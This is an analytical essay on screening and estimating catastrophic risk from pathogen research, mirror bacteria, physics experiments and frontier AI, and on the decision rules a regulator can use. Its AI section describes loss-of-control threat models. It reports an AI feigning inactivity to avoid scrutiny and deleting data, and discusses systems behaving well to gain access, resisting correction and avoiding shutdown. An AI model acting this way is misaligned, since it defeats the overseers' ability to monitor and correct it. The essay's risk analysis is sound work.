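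Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, and Covid-19 reached most of the world within about three months. The first mass vaccinations were remarkably fast, but they still began almost a year after scientists had published the genetic sequence. The record of laboratory escapes is also worse than the public tends to assume. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after health authorities had stopped the original outbreak. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Because that virus was not enhanced, the case is evidence about containment and not about the experiments themselves. The origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute, but the verdict here doesn't depend on it.

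In 2014, scientists publicly disagreed over whether to keep creating potential pandemic pathogens. The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for a halt until the risks and benefits were properly assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential to understanding disease and that laboratories could do it safely. Both sides accepted that an escape might be terrible, but they disagreed about how likely an escape was and how useful the results were. Those questions belong to later steps of the decision and don't affect the screen.

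It is harder to say whether any pandemic could cause an unrecoverable loss. Europe lost a third or more of its people to the Black Death and recovered, but European diseases, together with conquest, permanently destroyed many native societies in the Americas. People everywhere would lack immunity to a sufficiently novel virus. That is enough to place the few experiments that could produce a pandemic strain in the catastrophic class, though most virology poses no such danger.

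### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Some scientists used to find this idea reassuring. *Regenesis*, a book by the science writer Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, proposed that mirror life would neither infect ordinary life nor catch its infections, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells.

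Church was later one of 38 scientists who argued that mirror bacteria should never exist. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) report that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make such an organism themselves. They came to worry about the same isolation that had made mirror life look safe.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they recognise mirrored shapes poorly. In experiments, mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might kill just by growing inside the body, even without any special means of causing disease. Outdoors, the viruses and other predators that keep bacterial numbers down might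 be unable to attack it either. Infected animals would carry it to new places, and it could evolve as it spread. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

They are equally pessimistic about correction. Drugs might save some patients, but there is no way to treat a whole forest or ocean. They also don't trust built-in safeguards, because accidents happen even in secure laboratories and because someone could later remove the safeguard or build a version without it. They see few benefits that would offset these risks, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism. They estimate that the ability to make a mirror organism is at least a decade away.

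#### Doubts about the danger

Participants in a roundtable that the British Government Office for Science reported in *Mirror life* (2025) pointed out that a mirror bacterium's mismatch with ordinary life might let it evade the immune system but also prevent it from doing some of the things that make bacteria harmful, such as invading cells. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The participants thought that making a mirror bacterium would be extremely difficult, if possible at all, and was at least decades away, though they couldn't exclude a breakthrough.

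The immune system may also be able to detect mirror bacteria. Some natural bacteria have coats that contain mirror-form amino acids, and the body can make antibodies against them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* concludes from this that mammals are "not completely defenseless", but that their survival would depend on a limited part of the immune response. The British roundtable thought that some current antibiotics could clear an infection, while Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, cites computer simulations in which few of them would work. These findings are compatible, and neither offers much hope for a wild population.

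Participants at a workshop in Washington in September 2025 raised more general doubts. They disagreed widely about how the immune system would respond, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records individual speakers' views and not a consensus. One thought that natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a self-replicating organism, and several asked whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments at all. At another event, Gérard Escher of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for new science, argued for narrow red lines and warned that public narratives were running ahead of the science, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

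These objections make the disaster less likely but don't block any step towards it, which is how this case differs from modified crops. Adamala and colleagues have described a mechanism whose parts other scientists can challenge separately, in some cases by experiment. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that it shouldn't be hard to check whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, and his centre has proposed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to creating them. Clear evidence that immune systems would detect them would be a good reason to revise the verdict. Complete reassurance would be harder to get, since many of the risks, as the Government Office for Science notes, will remain unknown unless mirror life is created.

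#### What scientific bodies have recommended

Nearly every group that has considered the question wants to prevent anyone from creating the organism while allowing research on individual molecules to continue, but they disagree on how much to prohibit.

After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who co-wrote the *Science* paper said in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making mirror life. The British roundtable recommended guidelines to prevent self-replicating mirror organisms but opposed stopping all research, because that would interfere with promising medicines. Ireland reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee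 went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life. As of February 2026, no moratorium appeared imminent.

That month the World Health Organization (WHO) stated that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and appeared to offer few benefits beyond scientific curiosity. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) refers governments to the agency's existing guidance on hazardous research and does not itself call for a ban. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, urges governments to set up a dedicated global forum and agree on red lines well before the technology is feasible. But one participant at the Washington workshop thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

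These judgments aren't all independent, despite their apparent broad agreement. WHO relies heavily on the *Science* paper and its technical report. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the paper's authors. The case therefore rests mostly on the original analysis. That analysis is detailed enough, and the benefits of mirror bacteria are small enough, to put them provisionally in the catastrophic class.

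### Frontier AI

People could cause a catastrophe with AI (misuse), or an AI system could cause one that no person intended (loss of control). These dangers need separate screening because an argument against one may not apply to the other.

#### Misuse

The largest loss from a model that helps someone make a weapon is the largest loss the weapon could cause. If the weapon is a pandemic pathogen, that loss is the one already described for pathogen research. The remaining question is how much the model adds to what a malicious person could find or do without it.

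The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not establish that the models do help. A novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model can supply only some of this.

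Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the model is the wrong place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters for instance, and they point out that defenders can use AI too. Their argument is persuasive for fraud and much of cybercrime, where defenders see many attacks and learn from each, but less so for pathogens, where one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe and defenders would learn from it only afterwards. AI misuse therefore meets the criteria because of the biological risk, even if most misuse is ordinary crime.

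#### Loss of control

In the worst version of this scenario, AI systems more capable than people pursue their own goals, people can no longer stop them, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its influence over the future. Everyone agrees that this would count as ruin, but they disagree about whether it could plausibly happen this way.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson breaks the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk into parts and looks for a precedent for each. AI systems already surpass people in narrow domains such as chess, so general superiority is conceivable. Existing systems also depart from what their makers wanted. Tokson mentions one that had to sort data quickly and deleted it all, and another that learned to feign inactivity to avoid scrutiny. His precedent for what happens to a less capable species is that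 other species have been going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

He also relies on expert opinion, stating that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, only partly supports this, since between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance that high, depending on the wording of the question. Even 38% is very high, given that the respondents research the technology themselves. Many informed people therefore find the mechanism credible, though they may be wrong.

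The precedents for AI vary in quality. Past cases of misbehaving systems are good evidence that designers often fail to specify what they want, but those failures did little damage and people noticed them. Extinctions such as the dodo's show that a much more capable species can wipe out another, but they are an imperfect precedent because people design AI systems and may be able to switch them off.

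Tokson was responding to an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. That objection doesn't apply to a screen, which doesn't require numerical estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's later work is a more serious challenge because it disputes the mechanism.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates capability from power. A system becomes dangerous when people give it control over consequential things, and organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes would be serious. On this account, a company would not hand an AI system its most important decisions before the system had done well in less important ones, so a tendency to misread instructions or ignore limits would show up early, when it could do less harm. People can also restrict the system's access, monitor it and build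 in ways to shut it off, as engineers do with other machinery, so its goals do not have to be perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that catastrophic misalignment is possible but call it speculative. They want policy to aim at resilience, and warn that concentrating AI in a few hands for the sake of safety could create new single points of failure.

They have since defended and narrowed the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and explain that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that AI systems should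 not control critical infrastructure, and that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon.

Given that last concession, Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to treating AI as catastrophic depends on their expectation that such systems won't arrive and spread quickly. A decision-maker who isn't confident in this forecast has no strong reason to exclude frontier AI, which by definition includes whatever the most capable models turn out to be.

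Their account of deployment also predicts how companies will behave. Slow adoption in hospitals and power grids is weak evidence that firms competing to automate their own software development will be slow too. Good behavior in low-stakes work is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way when more was at stake, and a system trying to gain access would have a reason to behave well at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that models of the time showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not enough to do so, and recorded deep disagreement among experts about the future. That assessment of models' abilities needs to be repeated for each generation.

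Loss of control also passes the screen, because critics have given reasons to think its mechanism is less likely but have not ruled it out. Every known failure of an AI system has been recoverable. That is evidence about the systems that failed and the power people had given them, but it is much weaker evidence about more capable systems with wider access.

### The verdicts side by side

| Technology | Maximal loss | Spread and reversal | Verdict | Weakest step |
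|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified crops | Failure of a staple crop in many countries | Escaped plants may stay, but farmers can switch seed | Not catastrophic as a group; unusual organisms need their own screening | A mechanism may exist that nobody has thought of |
| Nuclear power | Loss of a large, densely populated region | Fallout travels but doesn't multiply; land can stay contaminated for decades | Dangerous, but not catastrophic for the world | One country might not recover from the worst case, and the link to weapons is left to politics |
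| Research that makes pathogens more transmissible | A pandemic worse than that of 1918 | The virus replicates, and vaccines arrive late | Catastrophic, for a small set of experiments | An altered strain might lose its lethality, and societies have recovered from terrible pandemics |
| Mirror bacteria | Lethal infections across many species | The organism replicates, and nobody could treat whole ecosystems | Catastrophic, provisionally | Mirror bacteria might not thrive or cause disease outside a laboratory |
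| Frontier AI | Misuse: that of the weapon. Loss of control: extinction or permanent loss of human control | Software copies easily, nobody can recall published weights, and a system might resist correction | Catastrophic, provisionally, by either route | Misuse: how much a model adds. Loss of control: whether people would give a system enough power before noticing the problem |

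## Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened

Enhanced pathogens, mirror bacteria and frontier AI belong in the catastrophic class, at least provisionally, because people have described credible ways each could cause an unrecoverable loss. The likelihood of such a loss is still uncertain. Insurers estimate risk from past cases, but here there are none. Analysts can instead look for a physical limit on the risk, break the disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities, extrapolate from smaller accidents, or ask experts for their judgement. All four methods are useful, but each has produced estimates that people trusted too much.

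### Limits from physics

A physical bound requires a well-tested theory and a complete list of the processes that could cause the harm. The best-known example is the answer to Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took this worry to Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. The surviving written analysis, Los Alamos report LA-602, dates from 1946, the year after the first nuclear test.

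The physicists compared how fast heated air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. A bomb heats the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, while the hot electrons radiate energy that escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Where the physicists didn't know a value, they deliberately chose one that favored ignition, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to the abstract reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the margin was thin at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce those temperatures.

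LA-602 concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but gives no probability. It mentions a "distant" chance that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and calls for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor.

The Castle Bravo test, whose yield far exceeded the prediction, shows why such caution was sensible. Its designers worked at the same laboratory and understood the relevant theory, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the lithium isotope they neglected in their model supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The comparison with LA-602 isn't quite fair, since the Bravo team was predicting a yield and the earlier team was looking for an upper limit. But exaggerating every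 known danger protects only against wrong values, not against a reaction missing from the calculation.

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1999 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York. Critics feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Two groups of reviewers also used observations to calculate the highest risk compatible with the evidence. For example, cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

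In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) objected to how two groups had interpreted their limits on the risk from the collider. Busza and colleagues had at first said that a limit of about one in 10,000 for the collider's ten-year run left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues, who used the rate at which stars explode, had a limit of two in 100 million for the same period and inferred that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was wrong, because a limit of two in a billion per year is compatible with a chance of destruction of about 63% over 500 million years. He also multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive. The limit from Dar and colleagues corresponded to up to 120 expected deaths, and the most conservative limit from Busza and colleagues to up to 60,000,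 even after they had refined it to one in 100,000.

Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk could be zero. They don't show that RHIC was likely to kill anyone. He objects that the bounds were too weak to reassure anyone by themselves. Busza and colleagues accepted the criticism, dropped the reassuring language and rested their case on theory. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to get new authorisation based on the revised review.

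The bounds also rested on assumptions, and *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined how hypothetical strangelets might evade them. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon produces fast-moving debris, which might pass through without doing harm, while two beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost at rest. The reviewers tried to allow for this difference in speed. Nobody noticed another gap until 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The safety case had contained this flaw from the start, although their corrected limit was still low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

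### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of experience into a formula. A safety argument is either sound or unsound, so a disaster can happen in two ways, and the two probabilities add up:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

A risk assessment supplies only the first factor. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, and a careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

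P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster ever happened, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report. The correction matters only for very low estimates, since a small chance of error hardly changes a published figure of 10%.

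Ord and colleagues think such arguments fail more often than one time in a thousand. They cite a statistical model in which between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. The RHIC argument from exploding stars took around 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in it.

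"Probing the Improbable" sorts the flaws in risk estimates into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may omit something, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

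The formula's result depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls to about two in a billion. A flaw in a proof of safety leaves us with whatever estimate was reasonable without the proof, and isn't itself evidence of danger. For strangelets, that estimate might be very low, because a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once. We can therefore use the formula to show that "one in a billion" is unsupported, but not to find the right figure.

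A better remedy is to add arguments that don't share the same weaknesses. In a 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes the machine created would not be dangerous. First, the black holes would evaporate. Second, any that didn't evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would still be a guide to their danger. Third, any that lasted and lost their charge would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but didn't think it settled the matter. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw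 would need to be below 0.15%, which nobody had shown.

Giddings and Mangano put no number on the risk in their paper. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and objects that such a figure is far smaller than the chance that it is wrong. That seems right, because people make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

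### Trees and smaller accidents

Where people and equipment can fail, analysts usually draw an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree starts with a mishap and traces its possible outcomes. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Both need a complete set of branches and a probability for each.

*Supporting information event tree details and probabilities* (2024) uses an event tree to model laboratory accidents. In one branch, a worker puts a virus sample into a centrifuge in the wrong tube, or overfills the tube, and it leaks. The virus may then reach the worker through the air or on the hands during the clean-up, or leave the building through the exhaust. Researchers reported using a centrifuge anywhere from every other day to five times a day, so the model assumes between 125 and 1,250 runs a year in each laboratory.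 It lets the concentration of the virus range from a hundred to a hundred million. The tree's main advantage is that it makes these guesses visible, but it can't narrow their ranges.

Tree-based risk estimates are badly wrong when branches that look independent aren't. If three barriers each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. If a single flaw also defeats all three one time in a thousand, the combined risk is about a thousand times higher. When one flaw defeats several barriers, it is called a *common-cause failure*. The bodies that license nuclear reactors have the most experience with such failures.

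Extrapolating from smaller events avoids having to list every branch, but it requires many small accidents and a reason to think that the large one would happen in the same way. Suppose accidents that kill at least 100 people happen once a year. If accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one that kills at least a million should occur about once in 10,000 years. If frequency falls only with the square root of the death toll, it should occur about once a century. A few decades of small accidents may fit both rules equally well.

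Laboratories illustrate the other difficulty. US facilities that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 749 incidents from 2009 to 2015, most of them due to human error, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019). These reports are a useful record of spills and torn gloves, but hardly any such incidents infect anybody, and none has started a pandemic. An analyst therefore needs other evidence to estimate the chance of the last and most important step, from an infection to a pandemic.

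### One laboratory risk, two answers

In 2014 and 2015, scientists arguing over the altered bird flu viruses published two calculations of the same risk. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) started with the record of US laboratories approved for dangerous agents. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught 4 infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does this work.

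For the death toll, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of seven billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Their article gave the low end as 2 million deaths, but it should have been about 17 million. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The error illustrates Ord and colleagues' point. With the corrected range, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from the fatality rate, which nobody knows. Klotz (2019) got either 8,700 or 109 expected deaths per laboratory-year from a similar calculation, depending on which fatality rate he used.

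Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made one of the viruses, replied that historical averages ignored his precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he adjusted the figures step by step and calculated that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. He compared this with the age of the Earth, about 5 billion years.

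The two estimates of the annual risk differ by a factor of about 40 million. Seven changes account for all of it, if his laboratory has the ten workers he mentions:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Reply from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viruses, which had caused no recorded infections, and only ten workers | 14 | A clean record is compatible with a higher rate, and laboratories under-report |
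| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The factor is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 3 | Some strains have no vaccine, and many workers behind the 0.2% were already protected |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure, and the drugs may not work on an altered strain |
| An infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the factor, and it also depends on noticing |
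| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Researchers used ferrets because they were supposed to predict spread in people |

The replies come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000 in the gap between the two sides. Without them, the two sides would still differ by a factor of about 400, which is large but within the range of ordinary scientific disagreement.

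Fouchier was right that none of the four infections involved a virus and that his laboratory was safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed several reasons their figures might be too high, including better containment and the possibility that a strain that spreads among ferrets wouldn't spread among people. But a record of no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years can't rule out a rate of up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to the figure Fouchier was trying to replace.

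More seriously, the precautions in Fouchier's calculation can fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure, and all the precautions depend on it happening in the prepared laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent out material that they wrongly believed to be harmless or free of a dangerous strain. Fouchier's calculation leaves out such mistakes. If one infected an outsider only once in a million laboratory-years, with a 5% chance of spreading widely, it would add a risk more than a thousand times his total. He later granted, in Fouchier (2015), *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk”*, that the factor of 10 was an assumption needing further analysis, that some strains have no readily available vaccine, and that biosafety measures can't stop a malicious insider.

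Lipsitch and Inglesby also raised the point about flawed arguments. If there is even a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong, and the true risk is then their lower figure of 0.01%, the combined risk is one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times what he calculated. His number isn't credible as a probability, though his calculation includes a decent list of precautions. Crediting him with a hundredfold reduction from the Lipsitch and Inglesby range gives a risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 per laboratory-year. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, that is still 20 to 200 expected deaths a year for each laboratory. The figure would be lower if the altered viruses were mild in people, but nobody can know that before making them.

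### Expert judgement and AI

These methods are of little use for estimating the chance of losing control of AI. No physical law sets a useful limit, past failures have been small, and anyone who draws a tree has to guess most of the branches. That leaves expert judgement, which needs people with relevant knowledge and, ideally, a record of accurate predictions on similar questions.

An eminent scientist's estimate can be very unreliable. Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly below that. Kent could find no calculation that could have produced such a figure. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and said it was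 far too large.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities for AI. It compares AI researchers who warn of disaster with the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Expert probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to use the evidence they have. This is a good reason to ask experts, though it doesn't show that their answers are accurate.

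In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of forecasting political and economic events) estimated risks up to 2100. They debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

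The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups understood each other's arguments, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

Neither group is clearly the better guide. People who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to study its risks, which would push the specialists' estimates up. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to forecasts about a new technology over decades. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at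 the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median specialist expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. These errors are a reason to distrust both groups' forecasts of timing, but they are weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

A regulator can't derive a single probability from these estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, the geometric mean is about 1.5%, and there is no principled way to choose between them. Under a rule that requires the risk to be below, say, 1%, whoever picks the experts would effectively make the decision. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* is right that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, so an opponent can't dismiss them as the kind of minute, speculative chance that would justify prohibiting almost everything. The superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.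 An official who sides entirely with the more optimistic group therefore still faces a serious risk, and would need other evidence to treat it as negligible.

The disagreement can also guide what to measure next. The institute asked both groups which developments before 2030 would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups, because much of their dispute is about the following decades. A regulator who waits for the experts to agree may therefore not act until the outcome is already known.

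## Deciding whether a possible catastrophe justifies precaution

Expert estimates of a technology's catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but a regulator still has to rule on the technology. Regulators can use at least five decision rules in such cases. We can test these rules on the soil bacterium from the first section, using invented figures.

Suppose the company asks for permission to release it. If the bacterium is harmless, farmers save $100 billion on fertiliser over the coming decades. If it isn't, grain harvests collapse across much of the world and the soil may never recover, at a cost of $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. Experts put the chance of this collapse between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Refusing permission costs only the lost savings.

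### Five rules, one bacterium

Judged by *expected value*, approval makes sense when the chance of disaster is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is about 1 in 1,000 here. Approval has an expected gain of about $99 billion at the low end of the experts' range and an expected loss of about $900 billion at the high end.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, approval leads to a $100 trillion disaster and refusal preserves the status quo, so under this rule the regulator refuses, however unlikely the disaster is.

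Taleb and colleagues defend *avoidance of ruin*, a rule that also leads to refusal, but for a different reason. If the soil would recover within three years, they would decide the case by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while maximin would still require refusal.

*Buying time* extends the expected-value approach with a third option, testing before deciding. Suppose the company could spend five years testing the bacterium in sealed chambers, on soil from every wheat-growing region. The study and the delay would together cost $20 billion. The study would catch a dangerous bacterium nine times out of ten and would never flag a harmless one. Testing first then has a higher expected value than immediate approval if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 4,500, and a higher expected value than refusal if the chance is below about 1 in 126.

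Sunstein's *catastrophic harm precautionary principle* calls for special precautions against the worst case. He defends it partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. He has also suggested that a limited amount of extra aversion to catastrophe could support modest forms of the principle. For example, counting the disaster as ten times worse than its cost in money lowers the break-even chance to about 1 in 10,000. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a different factor would move the threshold.

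| Rule | If the chance is 1 in 100,000 | If it is 1 in 2,000 | If it is 1 in 100 | What flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, yes or no | Approve | Approve | Refuse | A chance of about 1 in 1,000 |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | A worst case of refusal that costs more than $100 trillion |
| Avoidance of ruin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Good evidence that society would recover |
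| Buying time | Approve | Study first | Refuse | Chances of 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 126 |
| Catastrophic harm principle, loss counted tenfold | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | A chance of 1 in 10,000, or a different weight |

All five rules lead to refusal at the top of the range, so a regulator who is confident that the chance is near 1 in 100 doesn't need to choose between them. The rules disagree at lower probabilities. The size of the benefit affects only some of them. If the savings were only $50 billion, the break-even probability under expected value would fall to 1 in 2,000, but maximin and avoidance of ruin would still give the same answer.

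The regulator in this example knows only a range. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for such cases. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The bacterium case is harder because its range includes probabilities on both sides of the break-even point. The average is about 1 in 200 if every probability in the range is treated as equally likely, and about 1 in 700 if every order of magnitude is. Sunstein calls this way of filling gaps essentially arbitrary, although here either average would favour the study.

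### When maximin makes sense

Maximin looks absurd when the odds are known. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Maximin would require regulators to reject it.

Its defenders therefore reserve it for Knightian uncertainty, and usually add two conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The chooser must care little about any gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option must have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would surely take the second if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible.

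Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken under pure Knightian uncertainty, because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities to work with. The objection is stronger when the chooser knows that the probability is, say, between 0.02% and 0.05%. The bacterium regulator knows such a range, so maximin is hard to defend in that case.

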